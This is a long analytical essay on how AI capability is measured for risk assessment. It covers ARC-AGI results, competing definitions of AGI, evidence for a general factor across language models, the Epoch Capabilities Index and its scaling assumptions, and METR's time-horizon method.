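Scores on ARC-AGI-3 have risen quickly. At launch, every frontier model scored below 1%, and the best result in The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* was 0.37%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. By July, The Decoder had reported 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games at a cost of $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

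*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results of the 2026 competition, which the organisers announced on 4 December. Four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2, and the best reached 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. The winning score on ARC-AGI-3 was 72.56%. Outside the competition, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a special set-up called a provider adapter. ARC-AGI-2 is therefore close to saturation, the point at which a test no longer separates the best systems, and ARC-AGI-3 may be approaching it too.

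The test set-up can change a model's score greatly. GPT-5.6 Sol first scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, which puzzled its developer because the model had already solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official test hadn't let the model keep its earlier reasoning or condense a long history. No frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level of one game, but Sol finished all six levels with the two settings on.

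The Decoder quotes Chollet as accepting general-purpose settings available to every customer, but not software built for the benchmark. This follows from his definition, because the person who writes special software for a game has done some of the learning. In an example from The Decoder's report on the launch, Claude Opus 4.6 with hand-made software scored 97.1% on a game the software was made for and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

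The Decoder took this to mean that seeing the game properly wasn't what held models back, but Banwait's results suggest that it sometimes is. He gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the opening level of one game in several forms. It failed after 200 to 300 actions when it received the board as a grid of numbers, but finished in 12 to 24 when it received a picture. With a description of the layout as well, it needed 12. When it could also write programs to plan its moves, it needed 6, compared with about 10 for a person.

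This was a single trial on one level, so the exact numbers mean little, but the same model appeared either incapable or better than a person depending on how the board was presented to it. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't require a body, but a low score may reflect trouble perceiving the board rather than slow learning.

### Comparing machines with people

Other definitions take human performance as the standard. *Levels of AGI* (artificial general intelligence), a 2023 paper by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, rates systems separately on performance and generality. An "Emerging" system performs about as well as an unskilled person. "Competent", "Expert" and "Virtuoso" systems reach at least the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Systems are also classed as narrow or general, and a general system can do a wide range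 of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

Separate ratings for performance and generality describe the five example systems better than a single rating could. The best chess engines and DeepMind's protein-folding program AlphaFold are superhuman but narrow, while Morris and colleagues put the chatbots of 2023 at the lowest general level, "Emerging AGI". They say physical ability would make a system more general but isn't required for AGI, and they don't rate speed separately. Nobody has settled which tasks make up the "wide range" that a general system must handle, so two assessors could apply the same levels and disagree about where a system belongs.

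*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) specifies which tasks count. It defines an AGI as an AI that has at least the range of mental abilities of a well-educated adult and is at least as good at each of them. The ten abilities come from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from a century of test results, and each counts for 10% of the total score.

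| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

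Speed here means how quickly a model does simple things such as reading, arithmetic, reacting to a signal or moving a mouse pointer. GPT-5 gained 30 points overall but none for speed. Both models were fast at reading, writing and arithmetic, but GPT-5 was slow with images and sound and often took a long time to answer when it reasoned first.

The list leaves out motor skills and touch because Hendrycks and colleagues want to measure the mind "rather than the quality of its actuators or sensors". According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), this meant dropping six physical or sensory abilities from the human model. Reasoning about physical action counts a little, since one of the visual tasks is to say which path a zip should follow to close a suitcase, but physically closing it doesn't count.

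*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), by contrast, bases half of its generality score on sensorimotor ability. A system with perfect cognition but no ability to sense or move would score 50%, although Hendrycks and colleagues would call it a complete AGI. The results differ because the two definitions count different abilities.

Equal weights are also questionable. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, imagines a system that scores 90% for speed and 0% for storing memories. The speed score adds 9 points to its total, but he doubts that a system which retains nothing between sessions is generally intelligent. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that the theory doesn't settle how to adapt human tests to machines, or how to weight and combine the abilities.

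Hendrycks and colleagues largely concede this. They say that other weights could be reasonable, that a system that scored 90% overall but had no long-term memory would have a form of amnesia, and that people should report the whole profile. They also compare intelligence to an engine limited by its weakest part. Taken literally, this would mean scoring a system by its worst ability, and GPT-5 would get 0% instead of 57%.

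The most useful point in "A Definition of AGI" for judging risk is that some dangerous systems could arrive before or after AGI. Examples include "pandemic AI", which could engineer and produce a new pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, and "cyberwarfare AI", which could carry out sophisticated attacks on power grids or financial systems. A low AGI score can't rule out either danger, because neither requires a system to be good at all ten abilities the score covers.

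Google DeepMind published a cognitive framework for measuring progress toward AGI in 2026. It also lists ten abilities, but they are perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions such as planning and self-control, problem solving, and social cognition. Evaluators compare a system's results on each ability with the spread of results among people. Neither speed nor movement is among the ten. Social cognition is a useful addition for judging risk, since Krakovna worried that talk of intelligence draws attention to mathematics and away from manipulation. Hendrycks and colleagues include parts of social cognition, such as working out what somebody else believes, under other abilities.

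### Dividing by resources

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued since the early 2000s that advanced AI could be catastrophic, defined intelligence in 2008 as efficient cross-domain optimization. Optimization here means steering the world towards outcomes the agent prefers. He proposed measuring optimization in bits. An agent achieves 10 bits of optimization if only one in 1,024 possible outcomes is at least as good for it as the one it achieved, because $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. "Cross-domain" excludes systems like Deep Blue, which could steer only chess games. Intelligence is then the amount of optimization divided by the resources the agent used.

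Suppose one commander with 10 tanks achieves 10 bits, and another with 1,000 tanks achieves 20 bits, a result that only one in a million possible outcomes would match. The first gets 1 bit per tank and the second gets 0.02. The second commander's extra tanks produced the better result, but they don't make him more intelligent. Time is also a resource, so a system that gets the same result sooner is more intelligent, other things being equal. A body or a factory full of robots would count as a resource too, so using one would lower the score for the same result.

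Legg and Hutter think it is a mistake to build resource limits into the definition, and they use the example of the rat to argue this. Yudkowsky's version is also hard to apply because tanks, hours and computing power have no obvious common unit. But dividing by resources does separate how dangerous an agent is now from how well it uses its resources, which an assessor might otherwise confuse. The commander with 1,000 tanks is more dangerous today, though the other might be more dangerous if they had equal arsenals.

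| Definition | Speed | Breadth | Body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | Only how few turns learning takes | All computable environments | Any or none |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency | Only how little experience learning takes | A chosen range of tasks | None in the ARC tests |
| *Levels of AGI* | No separate rating | Rated separately | Not required |
| *A Definition of AGI* | One ability in ten | Ten equal abilities | Left out |
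| DeepMind's 2026 framework | Not among the ten abilities | Ten abilities | Left out |
| Efficient cross-domain optimization | Time counts as a resource | Required | Counts as a resource |

All six definitions count breadth toward intelligence, but none counts control of more machinery by itself. An assessor using any of them would have to measure physical reach separately, and usually working speed as well.

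### Whether tests of intelligence predict anything practical

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue in *On the Measure of a Model* that evaluators should measure generality instead of intelligence. They find three assumptions behind intelligence tests and accept only one, that we want systems that do many tasks. The other two are that some fixed set of tasks can represent what matters and that intelligence is a real property that explains success.

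Their evidence is that a model that scores higher on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 doesn't necessarily do better on LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer, or on tests of practical jobs such as answering questions. This is a fair warning to anyone choosing a model for office work. It matters less for judging risk, because an answer that people like isn't necessarily one that would help somebody do harm.

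Dhar and colleagues describe three engineers who design robots for handball, badminton and polo. One optimises for all three sports and succeeds. Another prepares only for handball and badminton, and the robot fails at polo. The third looks for a single quality of "athletic intelligence" behind all three sports, but no such quality works because the sports place conflicting demands on the design. The example shows that someone can pursue generality without believing in a hidden quality. It can't show that AI models lack such a quality, since the conflict is built into the example. Whether models have one depends on how their scores on different tests vary together.

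Their formal definition of generality is a model's expected performance over a distribution of tasks:

$$E_G(M) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q}\,[f_M(t)],$$

where $f_M(t)$ is how well model $M$ does on task $t$, from 0 to 1, and $Q$ says how much each task counts. Universal intelligence has nearly the same form, with a $Q$ that strongly favours simple environments. Changing the name from intelligence to generality therefore doesn't remove the problem of choosing the weights. If $Q$ reflects ordinary use, and one task in 10,000 concerns dangerous biology, then going from useless to perfect at those tasks raises a model's generality by 0.0001.

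Dhar and colleagues recognise that an average can hide differences between models, so they add a second measure, $\Gamma = 1/S$, where $S$ is the spread of a model's successes across levels of difficulty. A model that succeeds reliably up to some level and then fails has a smaller spread, and so a higher $\Gamma$, than one with scattered successes. But $\Gamma$ can be misleading on its own. Their formula gives a $\Gamma$ of about 3.5 to a model that solves every task up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder. A model that solves everything up to difficulty 4 gets about 0.43, although it can do everything the first can and more. Evaluators would have to report $\Gamma$ together with the difficulty of the tasks.

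Defenders of ARC reasonably reply that it is meant to predict how a system will handle tasks that nobody has prepared it for. Simon Frieder, whose research initiative entered the winning ARC-AGI-2 system, argues in *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026) that what matters is how efficiently an AI learns to solve new problems, not how many it can solve after training. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes the games as a lowest common denominator of novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation, and says that real-world tasks make the same demands. If this is right, a weak correlation between ARC scores and performance on familiar tasks isn't a fault, because developers can train for familiar tasks.

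The reply explains why a novelty test might be worth having, but the test's defenders still need to show that its scores predict success on new tasks outside the games. GPT-5.6 Sol makes this harder to show, because it solved an open problem in mathematics, which is about as new as a task can be, while its official ARC-AGI-3 score was 7.8%. The two missing settings explain part of the gap, but the score would still have been a badly misleading guide to whether the model could cope with novelty.

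An assessor should still run the tests for known dangers even if a model has a low ARC score. A high score seems more informative, because it suggests the model could learn to do harmful things that nobody has written a test for yet.

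## Task breadth and the evidence for a general factor

A high ARC score can be a sign of untested dangers only if models that are good at one kind of task tend to be good at others. People use "general" to mean this tendency, but they also use it to mean task breadth, the range of tasks a system does at a stated standard. A system can have breadth even if its abilities are unrelated.

A company could put fifty specialist programs behind one chat window, with a router that sends each request to the right one. One program might play chess and another translate Portuguese. Suppose separate teams wrote them and they share no code. If every program works as well as a professional, the bundle can do all fifty tasks, which is more than any person could. But you couldn't predict how well it translates Portuguese from how well it plays chess. If rival companies sold similar bundles, one might have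 the better chess program and another the better translator, and scores on different tasks would be roughly uncorrelated across the bundles.

The opposite case is a hundred chess engines tested on openings, endgames and very fast games. The best engines will probably lead on all three tests, so scores on the tests will be very strongly correlated, even though the engines can only play chess.

The difference matters for risk. If one of the fifty programs were good at hacking, an assessor who tested only the other forty-nine would not find out, but the company could delete that program without making the rest worse. With a system whose abilities go together, tests of its other abilities would give some warning, but removing its hacking ability alone might be much harder.

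Researchers compare many models on the same tests to tell which kind of system they have. One model's scores aren't enough, because a correlation between tests can only be calculated across a group of models.

### How to find a common factor in test scores

The method comes from psychology. In 1904, as Krakauer recounts, Charles Spearman observed that scores on different mental tests were positively correlated, and he proposed that a single quantity, *g*, underlay them all. When every pair of tests in a set is positively correlated, psychologists call the pattern a positive manifold.

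Principal component analysis measures how much of the variation in scores a single number can capture. Each model can be plotted as a point on a graph, with its mathematics score on the horizontal axis and its coding score on the vertical axis. If the two scores tend to rise together, the points form a long, thin, diagonal cloud. The first principal component is the direction in which the cloud is longest, and a model's position along it is a weighted sum of its two scores. The second component is the longest direction at right angles to the first. With twelve tests the graph has twelve dimensions, but the calculation is the same.

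In the simplest case there are $k$ tests and every pair has the same correlation $r$. The first component then captures this share of the variation:

$$\frac{1 + (k-1)\,r}{k}.$$

If each pair of twelve tests has a correlation of 0.47, which is typical for people, the first principal component explains 51% of the variance. If the tests are uncorrelated, it still explains 1/12, or 8%. With four tests, the share is always at least 25%, so a large percentage from a few tests is weaker evidence of a general factor.

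Factor analysis is a closely related method that tries to set aside the variation specific to each test. The general factor is the single dimension that either method finds behind most of the scores, but finding one doesn't show what causes it.

### What researchers found in language models

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, looked for a general factor in models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. They cut their sample from 3,862 models to 591 because many were near copies of each other, which could inflate the correlations between test scores. The twelve tests covered reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge.

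Every pair of tests was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. The general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation, compared with 40 to 50% in people. Ilić and Gignac had expected four narrower abilities beneath the general factor, as in theories of human intelligence, but found only one, which combined reading and knowledge.

Their tests were all in text and did not cover spatial ability, memory or speed, and a model may do well because it has learned similar material rather than because it can handle new problems. They therefore call the general factor "artificial general ability" and leave open whether it is intelligence or achievement, in the sense of what a student has learned.

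Another difficulty is that later models are better at nearly everything. Among children aged five to fifteen, height correlates strongly with skill at arithmetic, because older children are taller and have had more schooling. Differences in release date could similarly make models' scores on different tasks correlate.

Krakauer found that the first component captured 90% of the variation among 19 models with scores on the same five benchmarks. Krakauer then subtracted the trend over time from each benchmark, so that each model's score showed only how far it was ahead of or behind other models of its date. The share fell to 77%, so most of the general factor remained.

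Krakauer also argues that the factor has weakened. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among those released from April to September 2024, and 64% among later ones. A possible explanation is that developers stopped following the same approach and began to specialise.

The 64% comes from only four models, though. When Krakauer randomly shuffled the scores of seven models on four benchmarks, the first component explained about 64% or more of the variance in 5% of shuffles. With four models, chance would produce that result more often. A fall from 92% to 77% on five benchmarks is better evidence because each period had seven models, but that is still a small sample.

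I would put even less weight on another of the paper's findings.

 

Subtracting the general component from the scores on five tests forces the remaining correlations to average about −0.25 if the tests count about equally towards it. Each model's remaining scores then have to add up to roughly zero, so being above on one test means being below on others. The actual average is −0.24, with 7 of the 10 correlations negative, which can be explained without Krakauer's reading that models gain one ability at the expense of another.

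In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analyzed the largest recent sample, 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks, and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation. They then gave ten models three tests that psychologists use on people. The models' combined scores on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their averages on standard benchmarks, which fits a general factor well.

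Raven's matrices, in which the test taker chooses the shape that completes a three-by-three pattern, were an exception. When models saw the patterns as images, their scores had almost no correlation (0.09) with the general average. The low correlation may have more to do with vision than with reasoning, because the best models matched or beat people when the puzzles came as text. Either way, an assessor who knew only a model's general score would have had little idea how it would do on the image puzzles.

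Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how about 15 benchmarks rank the models tested on them. The median rank correlation was 0.73. It was slightly higher for pairs of benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests (0.79), than for pairs in different categories (0.68). Epoch warns that benchmarks covering many years of models will show higher correlations.

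In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component explains only about half the variation in scores, on a more varied set of benchmarks with many missing scores that had to be filled in. The second component is barely distinguishable from noise, but it has a recognisable pattern. Models at one end are good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and relatively bad at vision and very hard mathematics. The five models closest to that end are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five closest to the other end are all from OpenAI.

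| Study | Models | Tests | Share on one dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90%, or 77% without the time trend |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks from 2023 on | About half |

The percentages aren't directly comparable, because the studies used different methods and different mixtures of models. But they all find one large dimension, so language models are clearly not like the bundles of unrelated programs. Krakovna may well be right to expect skills at deception and manipulation to grow along with the rest, but none of these studies reports testing them.

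### The Epoch Capabilities Index

If one dimension captures so much, it makes sense to estimate each model's position on it. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this with item response theory, which educational researchers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Averaging the scores wouldn't work, because models take different tests and an easy test soon stops distinguishing between them.

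A score can't go above 100%, so equal gains in capability can't keep producing equal gains in score. Odds don't have this limit. A model that gets a share $p$ of the questions right has odds of $p/(1-p)$, and the logarithm of the odds can be any number, positive or negative. The index assumes that this logarithm rises in a straight line as the model's capability $C$ moves past the benchmark's difficulty $D$:

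$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha\,(C - D).$$

Solving for $p$ gives the expected score:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (C - D)}}.$$

This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope $\alpha$ determines how quickly scores change around that point.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an example with two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which both have a difficulty of 145.4. A model with a capability of 150 is 4.6 points above that difficulty. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, and 0.08 × 4.6 is about 0.37, which gives an expected score of 59% on WeirdML. The other expected scores in the example are calculated the same way.

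| Model's capability | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

The same 10-point gap in capability appears as 20 percentage points on one benchmark and 47 on ARC-AGI, so someone who saw only the ARC-AGI scores might think there had been a breakthrough.

The formula also lets us compare models that have never taken the same test. Say model A has taken only an easy benchmark, model B has taken only a hard one, and both scored 50%. A third model scored 73% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one. If both slopes are 0.1, those scores put the third model 10 points above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 10 points below the hard one's. The hard benchmark is therefore 20 points more difficult, and B is 20 points more capable than A.

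Epoch does this for all its models and benchmarks at once, and also has to estimate the slopes. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index combines 41 benchmarks. Each model gets a range of plausible values. Only differences between models are meaningful, so Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to get a value, because scores near the ends of the curve are a poor guide to a model's position on the scale.

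The same problem affects new benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, says its difficulty estimates for the hardest ones are probably too high, because few models have done well on them yet.

Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that highly specialised models may get a low ECI even if they are very capable in their own domain. The protein-design model from the opening comparison would be one of these, if it could take the tests at all. A company that examined only high-ECI models for risk could miss it.

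### Adding people to the scale

A single score seems to work fairly well for comparing language models with each other, but badly when the comparison includes people. Most people get nearly everything right on abstract puzzles like ARC-AGI and do little better than guessing on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. Many models do the opposite, so no single ranking of difficulty can be right for both people and models.

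The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab therefore built *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), with forecasts dated from 1 September 2026. The index assigns each model or group of people four abilities instead of one, with weights that differ by benchmark. It adds the weighted abilities together, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another, and puts the total into the same S-shaped curve. The Lab named each ability after the benchmarks that depended on it most.

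- **Scientific knowledge and reasoning.** The best models are probably above every human group, including committees of experts. On one set of chemistry questions, the best model scored 81% and experts in the field scored 43%. The Lab thinks this says more about remembering a whole field than about doing science.
- **Fluid intelligence**, which mostly means abstract puzzles. The best models have probably passed the average person but not the experts, whom they would reach in spring 2027 if the trend continued.
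- **Agentic capabilities**, or working through long tasks. The best models were just reaching the level of a skilled generalist.
- **Legacy question answering.** People appear to lead, but only because nobody has run these old tests on the newest models.

The four-ability version was much better than a single number at predicting scores that the Lab had held back. But only 6% of the possible scores exist, and the Lab's first runs of the calculation produced different sets of abilities. The runs agreed only after the Lab added assumptions, for instance that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that each new release in a family tends to improve on the last.

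Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, with the best models still below the average person on fluid intelligence. But the forecast may now underestimate models, since ARC-AGI-2, one of the benchmarks that define this ability, is close to saturation.

Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, offers a good explanation of how both findings can be true. Human brains are similar to each other, and so are language models, so each group has its own common dimension, but the two dimensions are only loosely related. A high general score therefore doesn't imply the same abilities in a language model as in a person. For example, we would expect a person with a high score to be able to count the objects in a picture, but we can't assume that a language model can.

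### Why abilities go together

Epoch AI describes two very different reasons a general factor could exist. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can only raise that one ability, which improves the model at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work to improve. Scores rise together only because customers want models that can do everything and developers pay for all the work at once.

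Krakauer mentions an older, intermediate explanation from the psychologist Godfrey Thomson, who argued in 1916 that tests could correlate because they draw on overlapping sets of many small abilities. For example, coding and mathematics scores might correlate because both tasks require keeping careful track of details, even if there is no single quantity called intelligence.

Which of these is right matters a great deal for risk. In the deep world, a developer who makes a model better at programming also makes it better at hacking and lying. The general score is then a useful warning for all of these skills, and it is nearly impossible to leave out the dangerous ones. In the contingent world, a developer could choose not to fund training in dangerous skills. But the general score would be a less reliable warning, because someone else could fund training in just one of those skills and barely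 change the model's score.

Most of the existing evidence fits both the deep and the contingent explanations. Krakauer's general factor remains after the time trend is removed, but it would also remain under the contingent explanation if richer developers paid for more of everything. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the general factor and the number of parameters. This favours the deep explanation a little, since extra parameters aren't aimed at any particular subject, but bigger models usually also get more data and more money.

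Epoch sees the pattern in Claude's scores as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect. Epoch finds stronger evidence in developers' heavy spending on specialised training material for particular industries, which they wouldn't need if improvement in one area spread to all the others. Still, this material might also be improving the models more widely.

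Epoch suggests separating the explanations by finding a test of something unusual, which no developer has trained for, and checking whether scores on it correlate with the general factor. If the deep explanation is right, they should. But outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't tell what is unusual for a model. Tests on which the best models do surprisingly badly also get more attention than other tests, which would bias any collection of them. The results on matrices in image form seem to support the contingent explanation, but they are weak evidence because they cover only ten models and may reflect a problem with vision.

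An experiment would be more convincing than another correlation. A developer could train one copy of a model on hard mathematics alone and another on an equal amount of ordinary text, then test both on chemistry, hacking and persuasion. If the mathematics copy improved more on all three, it would be much more plausible that a shared underlying ability explains the correlations. The result might also differ between skills, and an assessor would have most reason to test the dangerous ones first.

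Until somebody does this, a low general score, like a low ARC score, is no reason to skip the tests for dangerous skills.

### Whether equal steps on a scale mean equal gains

Even a perfect general factor might not show how fast AI is improving. Lewis's main argument is that this requires an interval scale, on which each step is the same size everywhere. Celsius is an interval scale because going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase as going from 20 to 30. Lewis thinks no measure of AI capability has this property. If you get 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test and I get 4, you are probably better at mathematics, but that doesn't mean you are 50% better.

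The ECI looks like an interval scale, but its intervals come from the choice of the S-shaped curve. To see why, take three models with values of 130, 140 and 150, released a year apart. Progress is steady. Now define a new scale,

$$S = 2^{(C-130)/10},$$

on which the same models score 1, 2 and 4. Progress is now accelerating. If $T$ is a benchmark's difficulty on the new scale, the formula for the odds of a right answer becomes $(S/T)^{c}$, where $c$ is a constant for each benchmark. This is just as tidy as the old formula and predicts exactly the same scores. No test result could show which scale is the right one.

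The choice of scale affects forecasts. Suppose a company wants to know when models will go from 150 to 170, which is a rise from 4 to 16 on the new scale. A forecaster who adds 10 points a year on the old scale predicts 2 more years. One who adds 2 points a year on the new scale, matching the most recent gain, predicts 6. They will agree only if the second forecaster notices that the new scores double each year and extends the doubling instead.

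Real measures differ in this way. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can do, measured by how long the task takes a human. Linear growth on the index therefore appears as exponential growth in time horizon, even though the models are the same.

User impressions are also inconclusive. The Rosetta Stone paper estimated that the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was possibly twice as big as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but many users were more impressed by the earlier one. The paper suggests that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the later improvement feel smaller, or that there were too few data on the older models. Lewis thinks the estimated sizes resulted from the assumptions behind them.

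Lewis also worries about the benchmarks, whose makers design them to separate the models available at the time. The ECI seems to rise faster from mid-2024, about when developers began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and reasoning also appeared then. Lewis found that benchmarks from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, so the acceleration could come partly from giving reasoning tests to reasoning models. He admits that this is far from conclusive, because a real acceleration would fit the same data and he didn't refit the index on older and newer benchmarks separately.

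Epoch's *FAQ* takes the opposite view and describes the scale as linear, so that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally "impressive" anywhere on it. It treats a change in slope as a sign of faster or slower progress, though it acknowledges that other things people care about may not rise in step with the ECI. This view has some merit, because a scale fixed in advance can still show a change in its own trend, and a sudden doubling in the rate of progress on it would be worth investigating whatever the units mean. In simulations, Epoch AI could reliably detect such a doubling within two to three months.

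One reader of Lewis's post replied that even temperature isn't as simple as he implies, because one degree matters far more to someone working near absolute zero than to a cosmologist. In this reader's view, scientists manage by choosing measurements that predict the outcomes they need and constantly checking whether they still do. Another reader said that nearly everyone who works on these measures already agrees with Lewis.

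The first reply seems right, and it suggests how to use the measures despite the objection. Lewis doesn't deny that they can usually show which of two models is more capable. A capability threshold needs only this ranking, since the company has to know whether a model is above or below the line. Claims about acceleration need more than a ranking, and they are much safer when the unit matters in itself, such as the number of successful attacks or the cost of completing a job. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, an earlier essay on the same difficulty, similarly recommends following specific milestones and comparing models' work side by side.

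### Measuring breadth by paid work

Paid work offers one such unit, and it also provides a less arbitrary way to choose which tasks count. A researcher can sample from the jobs that people pay for, instead of weighting ten abilities equally or using whatever benchmarks happen to exist.

OpenAI's GDPval is the best-known attempt to test models on a broad range of work. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* describes it as an effort to get a representative sample of knowledge work. Judges compare a model's work with a person's without knowing which is which, and the score is the share of comparisons the model wins. This is easier to understand than a score of 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). But it doesn't quite measure breadth, because a model that wins half of its comparisons might be about as good as people at every task, or it might always win at half of the tasks and always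 lose at the rest. Distinguishing these cases requires separate results for each kind of task.

The Remote Labor Index tests whether a model can complete freelance projects through to a finished product. In the Policy Lab's analysis, it is one of the three benchmarks that best define agentic capabilities, along with a test of software engineering. It is therefore useful evidence that the ability to finish a job is partly separate from scientific knowledge. In late summer 2026, the best models were far ahead of experts on scientific knowledge but were only reaching the level of a skilled generalist on long tasks. That comparison uses a handful of human measurements, so the exact level is uncertain.

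Both measures average over ordinary tasks, so rare dangerous skills barely affect the score, which is a weakness when judging risk. Paid work is more informative about dangers that depend on ordinary competence, such as a model running a fraudulent business or earning money to hire people. Many paid jobs take hours or days, and a model that does each step well may still fail to finish.

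## Time horizon: difficulty measured in human working time

In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo suggests accounting for the length of a job by comparing an AI system with people who have limited time to work. He thought that treating AGI as a single threshold makes less sense as systems get closer to it. He calls a system a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task. A 1-second AGI would have to beat people at tasks such as recognising objects in a picture or judging whether a sentence is grammatical. A 1-month AGI would have to beat what experts can do in a month on each task, which is much harder.

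Time horizon is an appealing idea but hard to measure, partly because it's hard to list cognitive tasks. A second of an expert's work can also draw on decades of practice, as when a chess grandmaster glances at a board.

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, uses a narrower measure called the 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it as the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

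### How METR calculates a horizon

METR starts with tasks that a computer can score. They come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and range from looking up a fact to jobs that would take a person more than a day.

Skilled professionals then attempt the tasks, usually with the same instructions and tools as the AI. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they average about five years of relevant experience. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which reduces the influence of one very slow person. If three people finish in 1, 2 and 8 hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 8, or about 2.5 hours, compared with an ordinary average of about 3.7 hours.

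Next, METR runs the model six times on each task, with software that lets it use tools. Staff choose that software by trying it on a separate set of practice tasks, and they check suspicious runs for cheating. The last step is to fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time $t$:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}.$$

This is the same S-shaped curve as in the Epoch Capabilities Index, with difficulty measured in doublings of human time. The model's horizon, $h$, is the task length at which its probability of success is 50%. The slope $\beta$ determines how quickly this probability falls as tasks get longer.

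Suppose a model has a horizon of 120 minutes and a slope of 0.6. On a 240-minute task, one doubling longer, its chance of success is about 35%. To find its 80% horizon, note that 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. The task must therefore be 1.39/0.6, or 2.31, doublings shorter than 120 minutes:

$$\frac{120}{2^{2.31}} \approx 24 \text{ minutes}.$$

So a model that does two-hour tasks half the time may be dependable only on tasks of less than half an hour.

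The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a simpler model, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human time. Success then decays like a radioactive material with a half-life of $h$:

$$P(\text{success}) = 2^{-t/h}.$$

If the 50% horizon is 120 minutes, the chance of failure is about 0.6% a minute and the 80% horizon is 39 minutes. The two curves agree at 50% by construction and diverge on either side.

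| Success rate | METR's curve, slope 0.6 | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 36 seconds | 1.7 minutes |
| 80% | 24 minutes | 39 minutes |
| 50% | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 10% | 25 hours | 6.6 hours |

The bottom row matters for risk because someone using a model to break into computers might accept a 10% success rate if failed attempts had little downside. The two curves differ almost fourfold in the length of task the model could be expected to complete at that rate.

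Ord's model has the advantage of explaining why longer tasks are harder: they give the agent more chances to make a fatal mistake. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared an exponential curve of this kind with METR's curve on a set of mathematical programming puzzles. The two curves gave almost identical rankings of the AI models and horizons of a similar size, so those data don't show which curve is better.

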